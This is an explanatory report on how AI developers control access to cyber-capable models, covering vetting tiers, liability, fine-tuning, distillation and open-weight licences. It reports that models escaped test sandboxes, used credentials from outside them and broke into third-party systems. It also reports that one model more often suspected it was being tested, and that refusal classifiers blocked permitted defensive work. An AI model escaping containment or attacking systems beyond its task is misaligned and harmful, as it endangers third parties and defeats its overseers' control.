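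OpenAI rated the new model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework and one above the "High" rating it gave the predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. The first users included security teams at the browser maker Mozilla and at two large security vendors, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. OpenAI planned to admit the other approved Red customers over the following weeks. In the meantime, it opened GPT-5.6 Cyber to all of them, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

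By default, software can call GPT-6 Cyber only from a network that OpenAI has approved, so someone who steals a customer's access key cannot use it from an unapproved network. Anthropic also guards against stolen keys. Keys in its Defense tier expire within seven days, and it bans keys in the higher tiers.

A staged release also limits the damage if OpenAI has misjudged a customer or the model. The company reported more attempts at misuse by malicious hackers and by groups trying to distil its models. During the summer, OpenAI's 5.6 models also escaped from test environments and broke into part of a major online repository of AI code.

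### When the model exceeds its instructions

Vetting is meant to keep out customers who would misuse a model. But the summer break-in showed that a model can attack a third party's system without anyone asking it to, which could happen even with an honest customer.

OpenAI says it has greatly reduced this risk. In its tests without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07 per cent of runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Cyber. But the company had trained the new model on a simulation of the summer incident, so the tests may understate the risk if they resembled that training. Even at 0.07 per cent, a customer that ran the model 10,000 times would expect about seven runs to go out of bounds, although most might be trivial.

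Anthropic ran a different test, so its figures are not comparable with OpenAI's. It put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running software, and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by getting out. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of cases, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. However, suspicions of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of earlier models. Anthropic admits that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

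### How many flaws the models have found

Most of the evidence for the benefits comes from the two developers. Anthropic says the first Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within about two months. OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of those flaws, 588 were previously unknown.

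Accounts of the Linux work differ. The Vanguard USA cites CyberScoop as saying that the software's owners had patched all the flaws, and TechCrunch as saying that OpenAI had prepared patches for 948 "potential issues". NDTV reported more cautiously that OpenAI had sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, and that Mozilla had begun releasing its fixes. NDTV's account is more likely to be right, because maintainers need time to check hundreds of proposed changes to such important software. TechCrunch put the cost of the search at $1.2 million, or about $1,300 for each flaw or potential flaw.

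Mozilla provides the best outside support. Its engineers have worked with both companies' models and must decide whether each reported flaw in Firefox is real. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said that successive Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs to find, yet Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled the previous version's discovery figures. Grinstead is not a neutral judge, because Mozilla works closely with Anthropic and his comment appeared with the launch. But Mozilla would gain little by exaggerating the number of flaws in its own browser.

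The companies' benchmark scores are less useful. Anthropic reports scores of 76.3 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and 61 per cent for GPT-6 Cyber on the CyScenarioBench hacking test, but according to a note, each company's scores come from different tasks. A comparison between Anthropic's own models is more informative. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 published flaws, while Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off rediscovered 81.3 per cent. Mythos is therefore better, but a defender who has to use Opus without safeguards instead loses less than the publicity about Mythos might suggest.

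Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Anthropic says that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws is now the bottleneck. Each new report adds to the work of maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, and a published patch can reveal the flaw to attackers, who can then target systems that have not yet installed it. In August Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, and OpenAI has announced a $1 billion programme to support government agencies and essential services with limited resources. This funding matters as much to the benefits of vetted access as the number of flaws found.

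### The objection to private gatekeepers

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued in June that selective access gives AI companies a new kind of power. Security firms, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. A firm that Anthropic or OpenAI turns down could lose clients to an approved rival. The AI companies also have a stake in who gets access. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude Security, which may compete with products that some applicants want to build.

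*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, also from the summer of 2026, by the defence and security think tank RUSI, makes a broader criticism about accountability. It accepts that there are good reasons for tiered access, which it traces back to OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, but asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what someone can do if a company puts them in the wrong one. RUSI would like developers to agree on shared standards, partly because a government can more easily pressure a company that negotiates alone.

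Anthropic has since answered part of this criticism. Its evidence requirements for the Red Team tier are public and fairly specific, so a testing firm can estimate its chances before applying. In October it published its reasons for refusing applicants, which included doubts about an applicant's identity, a main business outside cyber defence, and the risk that someone could force the applicant to share its access. Anthropic said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These reasons leave Anthropic a lot of discretion, and by December the list was no longer in the programme's public guide.

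The right to challenge a refusal has also become weaker. In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* acknowledged that the company would sometimes wrongly decline eligible applicants, and offered them an appeal form. The December guide has no appeals section and says rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Reapplying quickly may be more useful than a slow appeal when the problem is a missing document, but it is little help to applicants who believe Anthropic misjudged them, because the same company decides again.

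The US government also has a role in deciding who gets access. It takes part in reviews for the Specialized tier, and in September Anthropic could offer Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. Government involvement could make decisions more legitimate, but RUSI worries that it moves them into national security processes whose criteria outsiders cannot see. For a European company that is denied access, it may make little difference whether Anthropic or the US government made the decision.

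Somebody has to vet applicants, and no independent body is ready to take over the job. Anthropic says it wants defenders to have these abilities "as widely as we responsibly can", and the growth from 50 organisations to individual subscribers suggests that it means this. Even so, letting rejected applicants appeal to someone outside the company would be a modest reform, because Anthropic would not have to reveal how its classifiers work or admit anyone before their appeal succeeded.

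### Are defenders worse armed than attackers?

Some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage, according to TechCrunch. Attackers can download an open-weight model, remove its guardrails and use it without permission. On the Blue tier, the model may refuse to help a defender test whether a flaw is dangerous.

The complaint has some merit, because defensive work often requires an attack. A maintainer who receives 200 reports needs to know which of the reported flaws an intruder could use, and the surest way to find out is to write an exploit. Anthropic's Defense tier lets users confirm flaws but reserves exploit development for the Red Team tier, which individuals cannot join. The company warns approved users that its classifiers may still block some permitted work.

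But the disadvantage depends on how good the attacker's model is. RUSI found that open-weight models had come much closer to the best closed ones on cyber tests, although the closed ones were still better at the most difficult reasoning about exploits. A restricted model that finds a flaw first may still help a defender more than an unrestricted one that misses it. In response to the criticism, Anthropic has also reduced the number of blocks and admitted individual researchers, and OpenAI has made GPT-5.6 Cyber available throughout its Red tier.

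The advantage of secrecy will not last. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. If so, the restrictions mainly give owners of important systems time to repair them, and the value of the restrictions depends on how many systems they repair. RUSI adds that skilled people with good tools can do a lot with a less capable model. In late 2025, by Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. Even if every defender had Mythos, they would still need ordinary precautions, such as more secure logins and protection against phishing.

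### What the customer answers for

A vetted customer is responsible for its own people and tests. It must confirm that it has authority to test a system, limit higher-tier access to the team named in its application, and maintain the security controls it promised. A firm that serves clients must name a company officer who signs off on the service. In an archived version of its commercial terms, Anthropic also required customers to obey the law, make reasonable efforts to ensure their users followed its policies, and answer reasonable questions about how they used the service.

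The developer still controls the model. It stores the weights, sets the classifiers, watches for misuse and can close an account. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber also checks in with the company more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour, and that its systems compare what the model is doing with what the user has permission to do.

If an outsider got into a vetted customer's account through one of the customer's contractors, the customer would probably have broken its terms, because Anthropic requires outside testing firms to apply in their own name and Red Team users to work on devices that the organisation controls. The customer would answer to Anthropic and could lose its access. But Anthropic accepted the customer's word about its security, and would usually be the only party able to see the outsider's requests alongside everyone else's. If Anthropic ignored clear signs of misuse,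 a victim could reasonably argue that it had been negligent too.

If the model leaves the agreed target by itself and breaks into a hospital's systems, the hospital could sue both the customer and the developer, and each could blame the other. The customer started the test and should have confined the model to a safe environment. It could not easily claim to be surprised, because Microsoft warned users in its listing for Mythos Preview to take much more care when the model might reach important systems. The developer trained the model and had measured how often it exceeded its limits.

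Under these rules, an employee of the security firm's client would be less likely to use the model for a break-in, as happened in the original hospital example. In a managed service that Anthropic has approved, the client's employees can't send requests to the model. The culprit would have to work for the security firm, and Anthropic would normally keep a record of that person's requests for 30 days.

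## The right to fine-tune: hosted tuning services and Apple's use of Gemini

A security firm in Anthropic's vetted programme can run Mythos but cannot retrain it, because Anthropic keeps the weights. Permission to fine-tune is granted separately and is riskier, because a customer who trains the model further produces a version that the developer's pre-release tests did not cover. As a compromise, several cloud providers train a model on the customer's examples and keep the result on their own servers. Apple appears to have obtained much more from Google, which lets it use the Gemini models to build its own.

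### What further training can change

Fine-tuning can add skills, as when OpenAI turned Astra into GPT-6 Cyber. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also claims large gains on its customers' tasks. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains* (2025) reports an average improvement of 66% over the untuned models. AWS was advertising a product, so other customers may gain less.

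Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards. A model learns during training to refuse dangerous requests, and fine-tuning changes the weights that produce those refusals. A customer might remove the refusals on purpose, or by accident if its training examples reward the model for answering everything.

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Cyber exceeded its limits much less often than its predecessor after OpenAI had trained it on a simulation of the summer's break-in. The two models differ in other ways, so the simulation may explain only part of the improvement. But the result suggests that training can substantially change a model's restraint, so a licensee can presumably train a model to be less restrained.

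A licensee can make such changes without a laboratory's resources. OpenAI accepts as few as 10 examples for a tuning job and sees improvements with 50 to 100. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* recommends hundreds or thousands for good results, but Microsoft reduces the cost by adjusting only a small part of the model.

### How a hosted tuning service works

The customer writes and uploads sample requests with the answers it wants. The provider trains the model on them, which takes minutes or hours. OpenAI then gives the customer an identifier to include in requests to its private version of the model, but the customer never receives the weights.

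Microsoft runs a similar service on Azure and charges by the hour for each tuned model a customer has deployed, even if it receives no requests. Ordinary users in the customer's organisation may train a model, but by default only someone with an owner's role may deploy it.

Providers screen fine-tuning jobs before and after training. Microsoft automatically checks the training examples and rejects sets with harmful content. After training, it tests the tuned model for harmful answers in simulated conversations, using the same approach as for the original model. The customer can deploy the model only after this test. OpenAI blocks a training file if too many examples violate its usage policies, according to a rejection message a customer quoted in *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum.

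Customers' accounts suggest that the screening makes mistakes. The customer whose file OpenAI blocked said that the same examples had passed for an older model, and that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged none of them. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer described training models to turn user queries into plans for analysing data. One model passed OpenAI's safety tests, but a later model tuned on the same dataset failed. A reply on the forum said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, which suggests that the fault was in the tests, not the model.

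Those customers lost some time, but a developer with a dangerous model should worry more about what such screening would let through. The harm types in Microsoft's sample rejection message are hate, self-harm and violence. A set of training examples about finding flaws in software might contain none of them, and a defender's examples would look much like an attacker's. Such screening is probably better at catching abusive content than at catching data that teaches a model an unwanted skill.

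A customer's rights over a tuned model are limited in practice, regardless of who formally owns it. On Azure, a customer can use its tuned model, train it again, copy saved versions between its own accounts and delete them, but the model runs only where the provider hosts it.

The customer and the provider share responsibility in a similar way. The customer chose the training examples and is accountable to the provider if they break the usage policies. The provider trained and tested the model and sends out every reply. If the tuned model helped someone cause harm, the injured person could argue that the provider had helped to make it. That case would be easier than Megan Garcia's against Google, because nobody could dispute whose model it was. A company that modifies a model may also take on a developer's duties under some AI statutes.

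### Which models customers can tune

OpenAI is closing its self-service tuning platform. It stopped accepting new organisations on 7 May 2026. From 2 July it also turned away customers who had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new tuning jobs until 6 January 2027.

Tuned models work until OpenAI retires the model they are based on, which will happen soon for many customers. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shut down on 14 January 2027, along with all customers' tuned versions of them. A company that tuned GPT-4.1 on 5 January could use the result for nine days. In its policy, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it announced this shutdown on 14 October, three months ahead.

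Some customers lost their models earlier. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set 23 October 2026 as the end date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and several others, and for o4-mini. In June, o4-mini had been the only model available for OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, in which the customer supplies a way of scoring answers instead of a set of correct answers.

OpenAI's notices give no reason for closing the platform. Within a month of the first restriction, OpenAI also announced the end of its tools for testing models, storing prompts and building agents, so the closure looks more like part of retiring its older developer products than a response to misuse. Safety may still have played a part, since each tuned model is another version to test and monitor.

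Microsoft lets customers tune the same models for longer. It will keep tuned versions of GPT-4.1 running until 14 October 2027, nine months after OpenAI switches off its own. Microsoft also told developers that from April 2026 it would be the only provider of tuning for GPT-4o, and invited them to bring their training data and existing OpenAI code. In the same month, Microsoft (2026) extended o4-mini tuning to more than 13 regions.

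OpenAI and Microsoft's April 2026 statement left open who could adapt the models. Almost a month later, on 21 May, Azure still listed several OpenAI models that Microsoft's customers could fine-tune. So even if a licensor stops offering fine-tuning, customers may still be able to get it from a licensee. The risk here is small because these models are old. The newest OpenAI model on Azure's list was GPT-5, released in August 2025, and it was available only as a private preview.

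Amazon Bedrock also offers mostly modest models for tuning. In July 2026, AWS's list included Amazon's Nova and Titan models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. Bedrock can also tune models whose weights are public, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS and the Chinese Qwen models, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026). A customer who dislikes the provider's screening can download these open models and train them elsewhere.

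### Distillation, with and without permission

Distillation, or training one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher), also produces a new model from an existing one. OpenAI teaches its customers to do this with its own models, by saving GPT-4.1's best answers to a particular task and using them to tune the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, which can then do that task about as well for less money. If the training data includes the teacher's intermediate reasoning, the student can also learn how the teacher reaches its answers.

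Developers routinely distill their own models. *Model Maps* (2026), a study of how AI models descend from one another, gives Google's smaller Gemma 3 models as examples. Its other examples include an on-device model from Apple, which did not name the teacher model.

Developers commonly forbid customers to distil their models into competing ones, as the AlphaFold 3 terms do, but this is hard to enforce. A customer collecting outputs to train a model may look like any other heavy user, and if developers don't have to disclose which model they distilled, outsiders have little to compare the new model with.

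It can also be unclear what the clause covers. *Model Maps* notes that the term "distillation" is blurry, and that its meaning is expanding as companies try to prevent model theft. Suppose a software firm trains a small model on its own code, half of which its engineers wrote with Claude's help. The firm has trained on Claude's output, but few people would call that theft. A licence for a dangerous model would be better if it specified which outputs the licensee may use for training, and for what kind of model.

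Distillation matters for safety because a student model may acquire its teacher's skill without the teacher's safeguards. A model trained on the answers of Anthropic's Fable, for example, would not come with Fable's classifiers. But its training data would include only the answers Fable gave, not those it withheld, so good classifiers also limit what a distiller can collect.

### What Apple may do with Gemini

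On 12 January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration in a joint statement published by Google (2026). They said that the next generation of Apple Foundation Models, which power features such as Siri, would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". They added that these features would continue to run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for handling AI requests on servers without exposing users' data. The two-paragraph statement does not mention fine-tuning, distillation or weights.

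In June, Apple presented five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Two run on Apple's devices and three on servers. In its technical account, Apple describes giving all five the same starting point and then training each further, but it does not name Gemini.

Apple's executives were more specific at a press event that week. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) reports that Amar Subramanya, the vice-president for AI, said four of the models were trained on proprietary data and "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models". Apple has thus confirmed on the record that it used distillation. Craig Federighi, the software chief, said that Apple used none of the models that Google deploys to its own customers. Bloomberg's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) also reported his remark.

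The origin of the fifth model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, is less clear. It is Apple's most capable model and runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. Subramanya compared its quality to that of Gemini's best models but, in the reported remarks, did not explain how Apple had made it. It could be a student like the others or a modified version of Gemini. Federighi's denial does not rule out a modified Gemini, because a version that Google had adapted for Apple would not be a model that Google deploys to its own customers.

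The broadest claims about Apple's rights come from the press. In March, The Information reported that Apple could fine-tune a version of Gemini, had "complete access" to the model in its own data centres, and could use it to produce smaller models. The claim about complete access comes from one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the arrangement. Gruber (2026), a technology writer, and The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access and uses distillation* repeated the report without independently confirming it.

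Apple's later statement about Gemini outputs supports the claim about smaller models. It does not show that Apple holds the weights, since Google could have supplied the outputs from its own servers. "Complete access" in Apple's data centres would seem to require a copy of the weights, but neither company has confirmed that Apple has one.

The type of contract is also uncertain. Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) noted that the companies had not disclosed the terms, and cited Bloomberg's earlier report that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* relays a Financial Times report that the deal is a cloud-computing contract, not a licence. The rights granted by the contract would matter more than its label. A cloud contract that lets Apple train its own models on Gemini's outputs gives Apple a right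 that Google's ordinary customers would have to negotiate for.

### Why Apple's terms would not suit a dangerous model

Apple decides how to make its models safe. It describes its own list of sensitive topics, guardrail models for different languages, and testing by people who try to provoke bad answers. This is sensible, because a student model needs safeguards that suit its users. But if Google had found a dangerous capability in Gemini and blocked it with filters on Google's servers, those filters would not apply to a model running on an iPhone.

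Apple has also designed the system so that nobody can watch how people use it. Apple says Private Cloud Compute ensures that user data is "never stored or shared with anyone, including Apple". To use Nvidia's chips in Google's cloud, Apple required that they be configured so they could not read the contents of its servers. This is good for people who ask Siri about their health or finances, but it would rule out the kind of monitoring that Anthropic relies on for Mythos.

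Google was not necessarily careless in giving Apple these rights. Apple wanted a general assistant, and it is a large, identifiable company with a strong reason to avoid a scandal. A developer that granted the same rights over a model like Mythos would be relying almost entirely on the licensee's promises.

### OpenAI withdraws its models from Cursor

Cursor is a coding tool whose users can choose between models from different developers. In June 2026, Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had merged with his AI company xAI, agreed to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in shares. SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, as Fortune (2026) reported, and said it had already been training a model with Cursor for several months. The purchase closed on 14 August, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition*.

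Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would end the contract under which Cursor offered OpenAI's models, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI objected to Cursor's new owner. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI praised Cursor's team and did not accuse the company of misusing anything.

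OpenAI could act on that distrust because its contract with Cursor had a change-of-control clause, which let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after someone bought Cursor. Without that clause, OpenAI might have had to wait for a breach and then prove it. Any licence for a dangerous model should contain such a clause, because a customer the developer has vetted could later be bought by someone it hasn't.

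OpenAI also had a commercial reason. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision turns access to models into a competitive weapon and strengthens Codex. OpenAI may have had both motives. Cursor now belonged to a competitor that was training its own coding model, so OpenAI had reason to worry about distillation as well as market share, although it mentioned neither.

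The timetable suggests that OpenAI did not expect immediate harm. It gave Cursor 76 days' notice before withdrawing its models, the longest the contract allowed, so that programmers could adjust. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reported that Cursor could choose an earlier date. But OpenAI refused to supply Cursor with any future models, citing its responsibility to ensure that customers used Astra, its more capable forthcoming model, within its terms.

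The cut-off was also only partial. IDC points out that programmers can still use supported OpenAI models inside Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts. They can send the same requests from the same software, but OpenAI now has a direct contract with each of them and can close their accounts itself.

### What a customer keeps when access ends

Cursor never had OpenAI's weights, so OpenAI could end the arrangement from its own servers. How much a customer loses when a provider does this depends on what the customer has already received.

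| What the customer had | What the developer can cut off | What stays with the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access, like Cursor's | New requests | Its own software and the answers it has saved |
| A hosted tuned model | New requests and the tuned model itself | Its training examples and the answers it has saved |
| A copy of the weights, as Apple reportedly has | Updates and later models | A working model, until it deletes its copy |
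| A student model on its own machines | The teacher | The student and the skills it has learned |

A customer's training examples are valuable partly because the customer can use them to tune another provider's model, as Microsoft invited OpenAI's customers to do.

Apple and Google's joint statement does not cover what happens to Apple's models when the collaboration ends. Google could withhold the next version of Gemini, but the models Apple refined with Gemini's outputs would still be on people's phones and computers. Google would depend on Apple to remove them with a software update.

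## Open-weight licences: Llama, RAIL and permissive releases

A developer that publishes a model's weights usually doesn't know who most of its licensees are. Google at least knows that its licensee is Apple, though it would depend on Apple to remove the models that Apple refined with Gemini's outputs. An open-weight release is a non-exclusive licence offered to everyone, and each person who accepts it gets a copy of the model. Some developers attach long lists of forbidden uses, while others ask only that users keep a copyright notice. The choice of terms affects what honest companies do but has little effect on someone who wants to use the model for an attack.

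### Meta's Llama licence

Meta began releasing its Llama models in 2023 under a licence it wrote itself. The *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) gives anyone who clicks "I Accept", or who uses or distributes the model, a free, worldwide right to copy, modify and distribute it. Licensees own the changes they make. They may also train other models on Llama's answers, which many developers forbid, but must begin the name of any such model they distribute with "Llama". Anyone who passes Llama on must include a copy of the agreement.

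A company whose products had more than 700 million users in the month before Llama 4's release needs a separate licence to use the model, which Meta can refuse. Companies that pass that number later don't need one, so the limit affects only the few that were already very large. It protects Meta from large competitors but doesn't keep the model from criminals.

The safety terms are in a separate document, Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. Users may not create malware, work on weapons, spy, or remove safety measures from the model, and they may not let others do so. The policy makes no exception for authorised security testing, so a penetration tester who writes an exploit with Llama 4 may be violating the policy. Anthropic would approve the same work for its Red Team tier.

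The policy also denies people and companies based in the European Union the licence for Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. They may still use products other companies have built on those models. Meta blamed "regulatory uncertainties" around the EU AI Act, according to The Decoder.

### Responsible AI Licences

Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, are a family of licences that restrict how a model may be used. The open versions, called OpenRAIL, let anyone use, modify and sell a model except for listed purposes. A licensee who passes on the model, or a version made from it, must impose the same restrictions on the recipient, so in theory they bind every later recipient too.

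*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) compared 77 clauses from seven licences, including Llama 2's and one written for BLOOM, an early open language model. The clauses fell into 22 types, and almost every licence restricted discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. The ban on breaking the law would cover most hacking, but it adds no prohibitions beyond existing law.

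RAIL licences covered 12.1 per cent of models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, by 2025, compared with 61.5 per cent for open-source licences, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025). These shares apparently exclude models with no licence. The study also found that other organisations had added, removed and reworded clauses in their own versions of RAIL licences, so someone who combines two models may have to comply with two slightly different sets of clauses.

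### Permissive licences

The MIT licence lets people do almost anything with the material if they keep the copyright notice, and it disclaims all warranties. Apache 2.0 also grants patent rights, which end if the licensee brings a patent claim over the work. Neither licence forbids any use, and both let someone who modifies a model release the new version under stricter terms.

The Open Source Initiative maintains the usual definition of open source, under which a licence cannot prohibit particular people or uses. Llama's licence and RAIL therefore do not qualify. This also matters under the EU AI Act, which exempts some open-source models from certain duties.

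| | Llama 4 | OpenRAIL | MIT and Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is excluded | Companies with over 700 million monthly users at release; EU developers, for multimodal models | Nobody by size or location | Nobody |
| Forbidden uses | A long list, including malware and weapons | A list that varies between versions | None |
| What a licensee must pass on | The agreement, which includes the use policy | The use restrictions | Copyright and licence notices |
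| Whether the licensor can end the licence | Yes, for any breach | Depends on the version | Apache: patent rights end if the licensee sues over patents; MIT: no termination clause |
| Who bears the risk | The licensee, who must also indemnify Meta | Mainly the licensee | Mainly the licensee |

### The licences of the strongest open models

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, describe American and Chinese developers moving in opposite directions on licensing. Google and Meta have switched to Apache 2.0 for their open models. In 2025 many Chinese companies used MIT or Apache, but the leading ones now write their own licences. The MiniMax M3 licence lists prohibited uses and requires an agreement from companies above a revenue threshold.

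*7 posts tagged "janky-licenses"* (Willison, 2026) traces how Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, has tightened its licence terms with successive models. In July 2025, it released Kimi K2 under an MIT licence with one extra condition, that very large commercial products display the model's name. A year later, the *Kimi-K3* licence added that a company selling access to models as a service needs a separate agreement before making any commercial use of the model if the company and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in a year. Internal use is exempt. The newsletter Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it.

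The Kimi K3 licence requires users to comply with the law but has no list of forbidden uses. It also has no termination clause, although Moonshot could argue that anyone who breaks its conditions never had permission. The extra conditions are meant to make cloud companies pay.

The licence for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), is close to MIT but adds an unusual condition. A company that sells models as a service must pass Z.ai's "security review" before any commercial use if it and its affiliates earn more than $10 billion a year. Z.ai decides what the review covers. Brand and Lambert point out that the licence does not define "affiliates", so a subsidiary may not know whether it is affected.

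This is the only one of these conditions that refers to security, but it applies to the wrong companies if the aim is to prevent misuse. The largest cloud providers generally have security teams and know who their customers are. A small hosting company that doesn't vet its customers is exempt, as is a criminal who runs the model privately. The clause may instead give Z.ai some bargaining power over American cloud companies. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has a plain MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3* by the Italian technology company noze.

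### How dangerous is GLM-5.3?

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws. Its skill at exploiting them grew faster than the company expected.

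Z.ai published its test results on the model card, *GLM-5.3*. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in source code and trigger them, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent, compared with 83.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of OpenAI's leading models. GLM-5.3 did less well at turning flaws into working attacks. It scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's 24.4 per cent but well below GPT-5.6 Sol's 76.5 per cent. On ExploitGym, it solved 130 of 869 tasks under the longer time limit, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 293.

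Z.ai tested its own model, and noze gives two reasons to be cautious about the ExploitGym comparison. Z.ai adjusted the time limits for each model's speed, and it tested only three of the models itself, and GPT-5.6 Sol was not one of them. Even so, a company advertising an open model has little reason to understate its abilities, so GLM-5.3 probably does trail the best closed models at exploitation.

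*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in July the US and British governments' AI institutes tested Kimi K3, an open model weaker than GLM-5.3, on 41 ExploitBench tasks. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, in which an attacker can run any program on the target machine. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20 tasks. The article suggests that the alarm over open models may be exaggerated. But Kimi K3 scored only 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests, so its failure in July is weak evidence about GLM-5.3.

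Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He has a commercial interest in the argument, but the test scores give it some support.

During the delay, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to the model's riskier features. It also published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI, said he believed no Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed releasing weights on safety grounds before. The delay is a welcome precedent, but noze reports that the weights came out on 25 August, only 11 days after the announcement. Volunteer maintainers could hardly have fixed thousands of flaws by then. Anyone can now download the model, and further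 training can weaken the safeguards that Z.ai strengthened during the delay.

### What the licensor keeps after a download

A licensor that publishes weights can still use the model itself and choose different terms for its next model. On paper, the licence may also let it forbid uses and end the licence. The Llama licence, including the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), lets Meta terminate it for any breach, after which the licensee must delete the model. But the 3.2 agreement gives Meta no right to audit, so Meta would have to rely on a former licensee's statement that it had deleted every copy.

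As Shevlane warned, a developer cannot take back weights that people have downloaded. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to the president by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives the example of the French company Mistral, which released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

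Some RAIL licences give the licensor more power than it can exercise. The licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion, for instance, reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but the licensor cannot remotely restrict a model file on a computer with no internet connection.

Meta's policy includes an email address for reporting violations, so Meta relies largely on other people to notice and report misuse. They are more likely to notice a public app that omits "Built with Llama" than a private intrusion.

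The licensor has more influence over hosted copies. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, so most people who use either at full size will rent it from a cloud company. NTIA notes that legal measures such as takedown requests work better against large models for this reason. Z.ai and Moonshot could use their conditions for hosting companies to make them check customers or record misuse. But other developers quickly made compressed versions of GLM-5.3 that need less hardware, and a group with enough money can buy its own machines.

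### Does copyright protect weights?

If copyright protects a model's weights, a licensor can sue anyone who copies them without permission, including someone who has never seen the licence. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a case about human-written code, a US appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can be copyright infringement as well as breach of contract.

Weights are different because no person chooses the numbers. Engineers select the training data and design the model, then an automated process adjusts billions of values until the model performs well. American copyright requires a human author and at least a little creativity, however much effort or money went into the work. A developer could argue that its choices about data and training shaped the result creatively, but it would struggle to identify any creative expression in the numbers themselves.

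Peter Henderson of Princeton and Mark Lemley of Stanford conclude in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that copyright mostly does not cover model weights or outputs, so it is unclear whether the developer has anything to license. Copyright may well protect the code and documentation published with a model, but a user can replace the code and ignore the documentation.

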